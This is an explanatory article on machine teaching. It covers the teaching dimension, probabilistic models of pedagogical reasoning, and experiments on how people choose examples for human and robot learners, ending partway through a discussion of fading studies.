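# Do people naturally teach AI systems in ways that help the learner?

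## What it means to teach a learner well

Machine learning systems usually learn from people. A person sorts photographs into folders, steers a robot arm through a task, praises a program for a good move or picks the better of two answers, and a learning algorithm infers from this what the person wants. When the person already knows the target (a concept, a goal or a way of behaving) and chooses the input, researchers call the person the teacher and the machine the learner.

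A learner can progress much faster with some inputs than with others. In the early 1990s, computer scientists began studying how to choose the best inputs, under names such as machine teaching and algorithmic teaching. Experiments with human teachers came later, and many compare people's choices with the best choices in theory. A simple sorting problem illustrates most of the ideas behind this comparison.

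### Two labels instead of ten

Suppose 1,024 tomatoes lie in a row from greenest to reddest, and a learner has to find where unripe gives way to ripe. The learner starts out knowing that there is a single boundary, with the ripe tomatoes to the right of it. That leaves 1,025 possible answers, since the boundary could also fall before the first tomato or after the last.

If the labeled tomatoes are drawn at random, the learner can be sure of the boundary only after seeing both of the tomatoes next to it, which takes about 683 draws on average. In active learning, the learner chooses which tomatoes to ask about. It can ask about the middle one, discard half the row, and repeat, finding the boundary after about ten labels because ten halvings take 1,024 down to one. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two labels, one for the last unripe tomato and one for the first ripe one. For a row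 of a million, the teacher would still need only two labels, while the active learner would need about twenty.

*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) credits the example to Dasgupta. It has become the standard one, and researchers have run it with people teaching a robot. The usual version uses a point on a continuous line instead of a row of objects. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) calculates that, for an error of 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples or around ten questions of its own, while a teacher still needs two examples.

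The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with every example shown so far. For the tomatoes, it starts with 1,025 hypotheses, and the two labels beside the boundary reduce it to one. If a teacher instead shows the greenest tomato and the reddest, as someone might when explaining ripeness to a child, those two labels rule out only the hypotheses that every tomato is ripe and that none is, so 1,023 remain. An *informative example* rules out many of the wrong hypotheses the learner still holds, so the clearest examples of a category can be among the least informative.

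Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a number. The *teaching dimension* of a class of concepts is the smallest number of examples that leaves only the target in the version space, taken for the hardest target in the class. In symbols,

TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over T of |T| ),

where C is the class, c is a target in it, and T runs over the sets of labelled examples that single out c. For the tomatoes the answer is 2. Some targets are easier: if every tomato is ripe, a label on the greenest one settles the matter. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, go through the same exercise for the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and get one example for a threshold at either end and two for any other.

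Teaching sometimes takes many more examples than this. Goldman and Kearns describe a class that, in terms of tomatoes, allows only two kinds of hypothesis: the whole row is sound, or exactly one tomato is rotten. To teach that number 412 is rotten, the teacher shows number 412. To teach that all are sound, the teacher has to show all 1,024, because each sound tomato rules out only the hypothesis that it is the rotten one. Removing "all sound" from the class lowers the teaching dimension from 1,024 to 1. How hard something is to teach therefore depends heavily on what else the learner considers possible.

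A teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand that showing tomato 600, whatever its label, means "the boundary comes after number 600". One example would then always be enough. Goldman and Kearns call this collusion and exclude it by requiring that the examples work on any learner whose guesses stay consistent with what it has seen.

### A teacher who reasons about the learner

In a version space a hypothesis is either in or out. Belief usually comes in degrees, and cognitive scientists have mostly worked with a probabilistic model of teaching, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) set out in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. Its central equation is

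P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

Here h is the hypothesis the teacher wants to get across, and d is data the teacher might show. The right-hand side is the learner's degree of belief in h after seeing d, raised to the power α. So the teacher imagines how each possible piece of data would affect the learner, and favours data that would leave the learner believing the truth.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors data that raise the learner's belief in the target. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the data that fit the target. At α = 1, the chance of showing particular data is proportional to the belief they would produce. As α grows without limit, the teacher shows only the data that produce the most belief. Shafto and colleagues point out that this last policy is fragile, because it relies on the teacher knowing exactly what the learner believed beforehand and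 how the learner reasons. They kept α at 1 for all of their results.

Suppose a learner is considering two rules, "even numbers" and "multiples of four", and finds them equally likely. The teacher can show it one number, either 2, 4 or 8, as an example of the correct rule. One kind of learner reads nothing into the teacher's choice and treats the number as if it had come up by chance and then been labelled truthfully, which the literature calls weak sampling. If the teacher shows 2, this learner rules out "multiples of four". If the teacher shows 4 or 8, it learns nothing and still gives each rule a probability of 1/2.

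If a teacher of "even" shows 2, 4 or 8, the learner's belief in the right rule would be 1, 1/2 or 1/2, respectively. A teacher with α = 1 chooses numbers in proportion to these beliefs, and so shows 2 half of the time and 4 and 8 a quarter of the time each. A teacher of "multiples of four" can't show 2, and shows 4 and 8 equally often.

Finally, suppose a learner that knows all this about the teacher sees a 4. The teacher would show 4 with probability 1/4 when teaching "even" and 1/2 when teaching "multiples of four", so the learner assigns "even" a probability of only 1/3.

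| Number shown | Belief in "even" if the learner reads nothing into the choice | Chance that a teacher of "even" shows it | Chance that a teacher of "multiples of four" shows it | Belief in "even" if the learner knows it is being taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The number 4 still fits both rules, but the learner also gains information from the absence of 2, which a teacher of "even" would have been more likely to choose. The inference is stronger when the teacher favors the most helpful examples more strongly. At α = 2 the belief in "even" falls to 1/4, and it approaches zero as α grows.

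The teacher can then take the cleverer learner into account, the learner can take that into account in turn, and so on. With α = 1, the belief in "even" after a 4 falls from 1/3 to 2/7 to 4/15 and on towards 1/4. Shafto and colleagues define their ideal teacher and learner by the point where another round changes nothing. They add that people could arrive at the same behaviour without reasoning through these rounds.

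Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, supply convenient names for the parties. A *literal human* acts to achieve the goal, or answers as they see it, without trying to inform the learner. A *pedagogic human* chooses input for what it will lead the learner to infer. A *literal learner* interprets its input as coming from a literal human, and a *pedagogic learner* interprets it as the choice of a pedagogic one. (Some papers say "pragmatic" for the latter.)

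In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human takes the grass to show this. If the person takes the pavement, a literal learner that started from even odds concludes with probability 2/3 that the grass is off limits, while a pedagogic learner is certain of it. That certainty is a mistake if the person was only walking home, and researchers disagree about whether a machine should take that risk.

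### Demonstrations, feedback and comparisons

A tomato with a label is an *example*, an item together with its category. People also give machines other kinds of input. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task and the learner watches. *Evaluative feedback* is reward, punishment, praise or criticism for something the learner has just done. In a *comparison*, the person judges which of two outputs is better. Developers of language models call a collection of these judgements preference data.

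The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. In some versions the number also depends on the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each available action. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total discounted reward the program can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible.

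*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Those drivers were literal humans in the sense above, because they were trying to get somewhere and not to teach a computer. A basic difficulty is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind may not separate them.

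People also don't always take the best action, so the learner needs some model of their lapses. Most work uses the *Boltzmann model*, or noisily rational model:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

The probability of action a in state s rises exponentially with its value. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is better by one point, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. Economists use the same formula but tend to attribute the apparent randomness to reasons the observer can't see, so the person may be choosing perfectly well.

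*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the model beyond actions by treating comparisons, demonstrations and evaluative feedback all as noisy choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set has two options, both visible to the learner, while in a demonstration it contains every path the person might have taken, which nobody lists. With feedback, the person chooses between reward and punishment, and the learner takes a reward as evidence that its behaviour was at least as good as the person expected. A demonstration can narrow down the reward function more than a comparison does, because the person chooses it over many alternatives at once, but the learner has to guess what those alternatives were and may guess wrong.

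All of this describes a literal human. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2016) models a pedagogic one by reusing the equation from the number example, with reward functions in place of h and demonstrations in place of d. The teacher therefore favours demonstrations from which an observer would infer the right reward function. This imagined observer is a literal learner, which assumes it is watching a Boltzmann-rational person simply do the task.

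### Why the learner has to come first

The two labels beside the boundary are the best possible lesson for a learner that keeps a version space. In one dimension, a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) instead puts the boundary halfway between the closest unripe and ripe tomatoes it has seen. Labeling tomato 500 unripe and tomato 701 ripe is therefore enough to teach it that the boundary comes right after number 600. The same two labels would leave a version-space learner with 201 possible boundaries.

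Even version-space learners differ from one another. One that always guesses the leftmost boundary it hasn't ruled out needs only one label, on tomato 600. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) lists several such rules for choosing from the version space, each with its own measure of how hard a concept is to teach.

Cakmak and Thomaz note that human teaching is largely adapted to human learners, so there is no reason to expect it to suit an arbitrary algorithm. A lesson that scores badly against the ideal for one algorithm may still be a good lesson for the learner the teacher has in mind.

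A teacher who misjudges how the learner learns can teach the wrong thing, even when everything else about the lesson is right. Zhu and colleagues give the example of teaching a line through the origin with slope 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares needs only one true point, such as (1, 1). Ridge regression shrinks its estimates towards zero, so from a single point (x, y) it learns the slope xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. With λ = 1, it learns a slope of 1/2 from (1, 1), and the teacher has to show it a point such as (1, 2), which isn't on the line. The best example can therefore be a false one, and how false it should be depends on the learner. If λ is actually 2, the learner gets a slope of 2/3 from (1, 2), and the teacher should have shown (1, 3).

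Good teaching also depends on what the learner can perceive. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) considers a learner that has trouble telling similar items apart, as a child or a robot might. The model adds a penalty of c divided by the distance between the two examples. The best distance is then c, whereas for a learner that can easily tell similar items apart, it is as small as possible.

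Language models can also make mistakes when checking whether an example fits a rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) measured the effect with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, run with minimal reasoning because stronger models made almost no mistakes on the task. The model had to work out which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number up to 1,000. Each number was a multiple of exactly one of them, so a single number was logically enough to identify the divisor. The researchers first asked the model 20 times about each pair of number and divisor to find out where it tended to go wrong. When the teacher chose numbers that the model could check reliably, the model's error rate in identifying the divisor was often zero and always below 10%. A teacher who ignored the model's mistakes could choose numbers with error rates that were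 often above 50% and sometimes reached 100%.

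## People choosing examples for other people

Most people have far more experience explaining things to other people than training algorithms, so if they choose good examples for anyone, it should be for human learners. Psychologists have studied this with small games in which they control what the teacher knows and which examples are available.

### Teaching a rectangle with two points

Shafto and colleagues tested their equation for a helpful teacher on what they call the rectangle game. A student at the University of Louisville saw a rectangle on a square board, displayed on a computer. The student had to help a learner, who would see the board without the rectangle, work out where it was. The student could help only by clicking on points, which left a green circle inside the rectangle or a red X outside it. Eighteen students took part as teachers, with one, two or three clicks per rectangle.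 The analysis covers the 30 rectangles for which each student had two clicks.

No learner was actually present. The students knew that they were choosing examples to help somebody, and had to imagine who that was.

To work out what a good teacher would do, Shafto and colleagues simplified the board to a six-by-six grid, which has room for 196 rectangles of the permitted sizes. If the correct rectangle is three by three and near the middle, marking its central square and an adjacent one leaves 80 of the 196 rectangles possible, while marking two opposite corners leaves only 25. A learner who expects teachers to mark corners can narrow these to the smallest rectangle that contains both marked squares, which is the correct one. The useful squares outside the rectangle are just beyond its edge, because a distant square rules out only rectangles big enough to reach it.

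The students did almost exactly this. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into nine equal parts and compared how densely the clicks fell in the four corners and in the other five parts. The corners scored 87% on this measure, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. For clicks outside the rectangle, the researchers split the space between the rectangle and the edge of the board into three rings. The nearest ring scored 97%, compared with the third expected from random clicking, and the farthest scored 0%.

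In another part of the game, learners saw marked points and drew the rectangle they thought was right. The learners were the 18 teachers and 26 students who had not taught. The researchers told all of them that a teacher had chosen the points to be helpful. When these learners saw two green circles, they tended to draw a rectangle with the circles in its corners, and when they saw a red X, they tended to draw an edge close to it. Another 29 students had no teacher and instead clicked on two points themselves to find out whether each was inside the rectangle. Their rectangles showed neither pattern.

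With one circle and one X, only the students who had just taught put the circle near a corner, as the model predicts. Those who had heard about a teacher but had not taught did the opposite. Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out a teacher's reasons from scratch is hard, and that people who have just taught can instead remember which examples they would have used.

The comparison between learners is imperfect because those without a teacher also picked their own points. The experiment shows that people choose the examples a good teacher would choose, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learns from them, because the learners saw points made up by the researchers instead of the ones the 18 students clicked.

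### Line lengths and causes

In a second experiment, Shafto and colleagues did pass the teachers' choices on to learners. Twenty-eight students at Berkeley looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and picked three to teach somebody how the lengths were distributed. The model predicts that teachers will pick one short, one medium and one long line, which together convey the typical length and the range. Three cards drawn at random would mostly show medium lines. Nearly half of the teachers picked the kind of set the model predicts.

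Another 84 people each saw three cards and rated how likely various new lines were to belong with them. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw cards drawn at random. Whichever kind they saw, the researchers told some learners that a teacher had picked the cards and told others that the cards were random. Learners who were told a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines, whether or not it was true. This makes sense if teachers show the extremes, because then few lines that belong should be longer than the longest example or shorter than the shortest.

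Young children also seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Shafto and colleagues describe earlier work by Bonawitz and colleagues in which preschoolers explored less after a demonstration by a knowledgeable teacher than after the same demonstration by someone without that knowledge.

In the last of the three experiments, thirty students saw a diagram of the causal links among three events, such as two causes that share an effect, and chose two events to switch on for a learner who couldn't see the diagram. In that example, the best lesson is to switch on each cause in turn. Across three types of diagram, people's choices had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the model's predictions. These correlations are high, but each covers only the six possible pairs of events.

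But people don't always teach by marking boundaries. In a 1997 experiment, Avrahami and colleagues asked people to teach categories of semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. The teachers preferred members of the category and chose examples well away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues could roughly reproduce this with their model by assuming that the learner might confuse similar semicircles. The assumption is reasonable, since neighbouring semicircles were hard to tell apart, but the model can then fit examples either near the boundary or far from it, depending on what the researchers assume about the learner. The fit to the semicircles, which was made after the results were known, is weaker evidence than the fit to the rectangles.

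### What a good fit leaves open

A close match with the model doesn't prove that people found the best possible lesson. Cakmak and Thomaz make this point about the first version of the rectangle experiment, published in 2008. In that version, Shafto and Goodman fixed the number of examples in advance and compared people's choices with the best choices of the same type, such as the best two points inside the rectangle, not with the best lesson of any length.

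A learner who infers nothing from the teacher's choice of examples needs six points to rule out every rectangle but one, with two at opposite corners and one just outside each side. Participants in the 2014 version couldn't give this lesson because they had at most three clicks. Cakmak and Thomaz still think the results show that people's examples were highly informative. But a teacher outside the laboratory also has to decide how many examples to give and when the learner has seen enough, and participants in the rectangle game couldn't make those decisions.

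### Confident teachers and confused learners

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, gave these decisions back to the teacher. They wanted a task hard enough for people to fail at but simple enough to show why they failed. Their machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it. Three other blocks, A, C and D, make no difference. The researchers explained this to 20 people recruited online and asked each to create 3 to 20 examples for somebody who knew nothing about the machine. Each example was a combination of blocks together with the result.

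The teachers produced 8.2 examples on average, and only two stopped at the minimum. They then rated their confidence that a learner would get the rule. The average was 6.05 on a seven-point scale, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

Ten learners saw each teacher's examples, for a total of 200 learners. They predicted whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks. Half of the learners made at most one mistake, and the other half were right 71% of the time. Aboody and colleagues point out that 71% is well above chance, but a learner who always answered "off" would have scored 74%, because the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations.

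The learners also explained the rule in their own words, and 52% got it right. Most of the rest made one of two mistakes. Forty-two understood that the machine needed particular blocks but named the wrong ones, and 45 thought the rule depended on something else, such as how far apart the blocks were or whether they spelled an English word.

Learners who weren't trying could explain some of this. But learners' scores varied by teacher more than expected by chance, so the examples mattered too.

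Aboody and colleagues tested the quality of the examples by running them through a Bayesian model of a learner, varying which rules the learner considered possible. When each rule could join blocks with "and" or "or" but not both, the model gave the right answer a probability close to 1 for 15 of the 20 teachers. When rules could mix the two, as in "B together with either E or C", it did so for only 5. The model took into account that a teacher had chosen the examples. Without that assumption, the counts were modestly lower, at 13 and 2.

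The researchers conclude that the teachers chose informative examples but considered too few of the hypotheses the learner might have. For example, a teacher might naturally show that B and E together turn the machine on, that B alone doesn't, and that E alone doesn't. These three examples rule out every alternative that uses only "and" or only "or", but not "B together with either E or C", because the learner has never seen B with C.

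But a teacher can also rule out all the mixed rules without using any more examples, by showing that B and E together turn the machine on, that A, B, C and D together don't, and that A, C, D and E together don't. Under any rule made from "and" and "or", adding a block never turns the machine off, and removing one never turns it on. So every combination with both B and E must work, and every combination that lacks either must fail. Three examples are therefore enough for this whole family of rules, but most of the teachers gave several more and still didn't rule out all the alternatives. Their examples were good for a narrow set of hypotheses, but well short of the best possible lesson.

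If the teachers' problem was that they thought too narrowly, their examples should work better for learners who also think narrowly. Aboody and colleagues tested this by showing the same examples to 200 new learners, who had first found out how two other machines worked. One machine lit up for one particular block out of three, and the other needed three particular blocks out of six. The new learners judged 92% of the combinations correctly, compared with about 85% for the earlier learners, and far more of them could state the rule.

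| Learner's explanation | No introduction (200 learners) | After seeing two other machines (200 learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 104 | 150 |
| A rule about which blocks are present, but the wrong blocks | 42 | 39 |
| A different kind of rule, such as distance or spelling | 45 | 7 |
| Uninformative | 9 | 4 |

The introduction nearly eliminated theories about distance and spelling but hardly changed the number of learners who named the wrong blocks. About half of the unsuccessful lessons therefore seem to have failed because the teachers didn't anticipate outlandish theories. The rest could have failed because of mixed rules, careless learners or weak examples, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

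There is some doubt about even the half it does explain. One of the introductory machines needed several blocks at once, like the target machine, so it may have given away part of the answer as well as the kind of answer to look for. The teachers also worked with pictures on a web page, which Aboody and colleagues acknowledge may have prevented some kinds of examples. For instance, it is hard to refute a theory about distance without being able to move the blocks.

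### Simple necklaces

In the machine task, a learner could suspect almost anything. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a game with much more limited possibilities in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They studied how people teach an abstraction, meaning knowledge that the learner can reuse in new situations. For instance, a knitter who learns a stitch from one scarf can use it in a hat.

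The researchers recruited 151 people online to play master craftsmen teaching an apprentice to make necklaces. Each necklace had ten orange or green beads. Each village liked three motifs, which were patterns of two or three beads, and bought only necklaces that contained all three. The teacher saw a village's motifs and made a single necklace, from which the apprentice would have to work out the motifs. Each teacher did this for 18 villages and could earn a bonus of up to a dollar if later participants learned well from the necklaces.

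If the two colours are written as 0 and 1, a village might like the motifs 000, 11 and 001. Both 0000000111 and 0001100011 would sell there. The first could have come from 13 other sets of motifs, and the second from 46. A teacher who thinks about what the apprentice will infer should therefore favour 0000000111.

As in this case, necklaces with fewer possible interpretations tend to look simpler. Ham and colleagues measured simplicity by estimating algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a sequence. The Bayesian model of a helpful teacher made simpler necklaces than those picked at random from all the ones that would sell, and human teachers made even simpler ones.

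In a second experiment, 295 learners each saw one necklace from each of 18 villages. A third of the necklaces came from the human teachers, a third came from the model and a third were chosen at random. The learners didn't know that the necklaces came from different sources. They tried to name each village's three motifs and then made two new necklaces.

Learners named more motifs after seeing simpler necklaces, and the necklaces they made themselves came closer to ones that would sell. They also did better with the human teachers' necklaces than with the model's or the random ones. The model's necklaces helped learners name more motifs than the random ones did, but gave no clear advantage when learners made new necklaces.

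From one necklace, learners correctly named about one of the three motifs on average. But even a simulated learner that assumed the teacher had picked at random, and made ideal use of the information, averaged only 1.17. The learners' poor scores therefore have more to do with the limits of a single example than with bad teaching.

The human teachers may have outperformed the model because they understood their audience better. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, which shows the three motifs in order from the left. The model gave a higher probability to 1000000101, where the motifs are harder to pick out in sequence. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for this left-to-right layout to the Bayesian model, it matched people's choices better. A model based only on a preference for simple necklaces, with no reasoning about the learner, did worse than the Bayesian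 model, so the teachers don't seem to have made simple necklaces merely because they were easy or attractive.

### How well do teachers know what the learner is thinking?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that people choose examples well but misjudge the learner's beliefs. The idea fits the cases where learners wondered about spelling and distance, but the teachers of the B-and-E rule also missed better examples. The necklace teachers seem to have understood their learners rather well.

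A likely reason for the contrast is that the necklace game spelled out what a motif could be, and teachers could safely guess that learners read from left to right too. Teachers in the machine task already knew the answer and had to imagine what a stranger might suspect. Psychologists call the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge the curse of knowledge.

People are at least partly aware of the problem, though. In *Ask or Tell* (Osborn Popp and Gureckis, 2020), 50 people guided a computerised student in stacking three coloured blocks. The teachers couldn't see the student's blocks, but they knew the blocks began in one of two equally likely arrangements. They lost a point each time they asked about a block's position or told the student to move one. They gained ten points for a correct tower and lost ten for a wrong one.

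The researchers chose five starting positions in which the best first step was a question and five in which it was an instruction. People favoured questions even when asking lost them points. In a follow-up with students that sometimes ignored instructions or gave wrong answers, people asked more as their uncertainty grew. So these teachers were, if anything, too keen to check on the student. But the screen listed both possible arrangements for them, whereas the teachers in the machine task had no list of theories that a learner might hold. Aboody and colleagues leave open whether such teachers fail to think of the theories or dismiss them too quickly.

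Being able to ask questions doesn't always solve the problem either. In a 2004 study by Chi and colleagues, which Aboody and colleagues cite, college students tutored eighth-graders about the circulatory system for one and a half to two hours. Although the tutors could ask whatever they liked, they tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew, and sometimes overlooked or failed to correct misconceptions.

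A teacher can also be wrong about how somebody learns. *Does the public know what researchers know?*, a 2023 survey about how children learn words, found that adults tend to disfavour difficult learning conditions for children, such as spreading practice out over time, even though children might benefit from them. A teacher with this bias could plan the wrong lesson even if they knew exactly what a child believed.

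A teacher and a learner may not perceive the same things. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) note that studies of teaching often assume they do. When the researchers varied how much the two perceived in common, demonstrations were more robust to the differences than verbal explanations were.

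## Teaching a robot which objects can be picked up

Most of the teachers described so far were teaching another person, real or imagined. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, gave people a version of the tomato problem with a robot as the learner. They replaced the tomatoes with everyday objects that ranged from easy to impossible to pick up with one hand, and the teacher had to convey the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects.

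Khan and colleagues chose this task because two lines of research lead to opposite recommendations for how to teach it. Work on the teaching dimension supports the *boundary strategy*, which starts with the two objects on either side of the boundary between those that can be picked up and those that can't.

The opposite approach is *curriculum learning*, which means training a learner on examples in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) traces the idea to Elman (1993) and Bengio and colleagues (2009). A common justification is that many learning algorithms improve in small steps and can get stuck at a mediocre answer, and that an easier version of the problem may steer them towards a better one. On a line of objects, the easiest are farthest from the boundary, so a curriculum starts at the two ends and works inwards. Khan and colleagues call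 this the *extreme strategy*. McCandliss and colleagues had used a similar strategy to teach Japanese listeners the difference between English r and l, beginning with over-articulated sounds.

### Thirty-one teachers and a robot that didn't learn

The teachers were 31 paid participants from the University of Wisconsin–Madison campus, with an average age of 21. Each worked alone with 31 cards showing photographs of food, furniture, animals and other common things. They arranged the cards along a ruler on a long table by how graspable each thing was, from a toothbrush at one end to a building at the other. Those two cards stayed on the table, leaving 29 for teaching. The participants then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card, so everyone had their own ordering and boundary between the two labels.

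Next, the researchers asked the participant to leave the room, supposedly so that the robot could look over the cards without seeing the backs. They wanted people to believe that the robot knew where each card lay on the ruler and lacked only the labels. The robot, a humanlike Wakamaru made by Mitsubishi, learned nothing and only followed movement in the room with its gaze, so every teacher had the same experience.

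The participant then held up cards one at a time and told the robot about each. Sixteen people could use whatever words they liked, and fifteen could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The researchers asked everyone to use as few cards as they felt necessary.

People used about eight cards on average, and the longest lesson used 15. Twenty of the 31 people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Nobody started at or near the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. If they had picked at random, about one of them would have started with the most graspable object. Most people said afterwards that they wanted to start with clear examples.

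| Strategy | What the teacher does | Free speech (16 people) | Two phrases only (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Starts with clear cases of both kinds and moves towards the boundary | 6 | 8 |
| Linear | Goes along the ruler in one direction | 7 | 7 |
| Positive-only | Shows only graspable objects | 3 | 0 |
| Boundary | Starts with the objects on either side of the boundary | 0 | 0 |

The even split between extreme and linear teachers is approximate. Khan and colleagues counted people as extreme if their first two cards had different labels, and as linear if the labels matched and the lesson later included objects that weren't graspable. They moved two people into the extreme group by hand and acknowledge that at least one other could fit either group. But nobody would count as a boundary teacher, however the lessons were sorted.

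The three positive-only teachers all explained to the robot why their objects were graspable, and may have felt that this made counterexamples unnecessary. Khan and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two speech conditions, but the numbers are very small. Even if speech made no difference, all three teachers would be in the free-speech group about one time in eight.

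To check whether the extreme teachers worked inwards, the researchers measured the gap on the ruler between the closest two cards with different labels. The gap shrank gradually over the lesson. But it can never widen, and it would also tend to shrink if a teacher drew cards at random, so its shrinking is weaker evidence for a curriculum than the choice of opening cards.

### When clear examples are the better choice

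These lessons are poor for a learner that keeps a version space and knows that only position on the ruler matters. Two cards would have been enough, but the teachers used about eight and didn't start with either of the two needed. Khan and colleagues suggest that the teachers had a different learner in mind, perhaps without realising it. People think of everyday objects as having many features, and a robot told that a toothbrush is graspable and a building isn't could guess that "graspable" refers to colour, price or age.

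In the model, each object has d features, each a number between 0 and 1. An object is graspable if its first feature is at least 1/2, whatever its other features are. The learner considers every rule that puts a threshold on a single feature, discards the rules that conflict with the examples, and picks at random from the rest. The teacher pays attention only to the first feature, so the objects' other features take random values.

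Suppose the teacher shows one graspable and one ungraspable object, equally far from the boundary and a distance w apart on the feature that matters. (Khan and colleagues prove that a symmetrical pair is best.) On every feature, the thresholds consistent with both examples lie between the two objects. These thresholds span an interval of length w on the feature that matters. On the irrelevant features, their intervals have a total length c, the sum of the pair's differences on those features. The learner then picks a threshold on the right feature with probability w/(w + c).

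A rule about a wrong feature is no better than a coin toss, with an error of 1/2. A threshold on the right feature misclassifies the objects that lie between it and the true boundary, and on average this is w/4 of all objects. The expected error is therefore

R = w/(w + c) · w/4 + c/(w + c) · 1/2 = (w²/2 + c) / (2(w + c)).

If c = 0, this is just w/4, so the objects should be as close together as possible. With any irrelevant differences at all, the same choice is the worst one. As w shrinks to 0 the learner almost never picks a rule about the right feature, because so few of the surviving rules are about it, and its error rises to 1/2. To find the best distance in between, set the derivative of R with respect to w to zero. This gives w² + 2cw − 2c = 0, and so

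w = √(c² + 2c) − c.

| Irrelevant differences, c | Best distance, w | Error with a pair at the boundary | Error at the best distance | Error with a pair at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 50% | 36.6% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 50% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 50% | 47.7% | 47.7% |

Two random objects differ by 1/3 on average on any one feature, so c averages (d − 1)/3. With only ten features, this average is 3, and the objects at the two ends of the range are already almost as good as the ideal pair. A teacher who suspects that the learner is considering many features can therefore show the two most extreme objects without calculating the ideal pair.

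The model also explains why the examples move inwards. An irrelevant feature remains a candidate only if it happens to separate the examples so far, with all the graspable objects on one side. The probability of this is 1 with one object of each kind, 1/3 with two, 1/10 with three and 1/35 with four. As irrelevant features are ruled out, c falls, and so does the best distance. With nine irrelevant features and c at its average value, the best distance is 0.87 for the first pair, 0.65 for the second, 0.39 for the third and 0.21 for the fourth.

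Starting with clear examples can therefore be sensible when the learner doesn't know which feature matters, though it is a poor choice when the learner does. This doesn't show that the 31 teachers were reasoning about irrelevant features. Khan and colleagues built the model after seeing the results, to explain the extreme strategy, which 14 of the 31 teachers used. They didn't know how many features the teachers imagined, so they drew curves for several numbers, and some of the curves roughly matched the shrinking gap.

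The result also depends on how the learner picks a rule. In the model, the learner is more likely to pick a feature if a wider range of thresholds on it fits the examples. Suppose the learner instead picks at random, with equal probability, among the features that still fit, and then picks a threshold. After the first pair, all d features still fit, so the learner picks the right one with probability 1/d however far apart the objects are. Its error on that feature is still w/4, so the boundary pair is again best. Uncertainty about which feature matters therefore justifies clear examples only if a large difference also makes a feature seem more plausible to the learner.

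Even then, the order matters only because the model evaluates the teacher after every pair. The rules that remain at the end of a lesson depend on which examples the teacher showed, not on their order.

The experiment could have given people other reasons to start with clear cases. They may have been less sure of their own labels near the boundary. The robot also gave no sign of having understood, which might have encouraged them to be cautious and add more cards. Since the robot couldn't learn, nobody could compare how much it would have gained from the different strategies.

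Khan and colleagues predicted that people should start at the boundary if the objects have no irrelevant features. If people don't, that could count against their explanation. They planned to test this but hadn't done so.

### Do learners benefit from clear examples first?

In *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, Pashler and Mozer (2013) tested the other half of the argument by using a computer to teach students in San Diego. Some students trained on difficult examples throughout, while others started with exaggerated examples that became harder. Everyone then took the same difficult test.

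When there was only one feature and the students knew what it was, the easier start made no significant difference. For instance, students who had to tell tones slightly longer than half a second from slightly shorter ones scored 68% after the easier start and 66% without it. The results for line lengths were similar.

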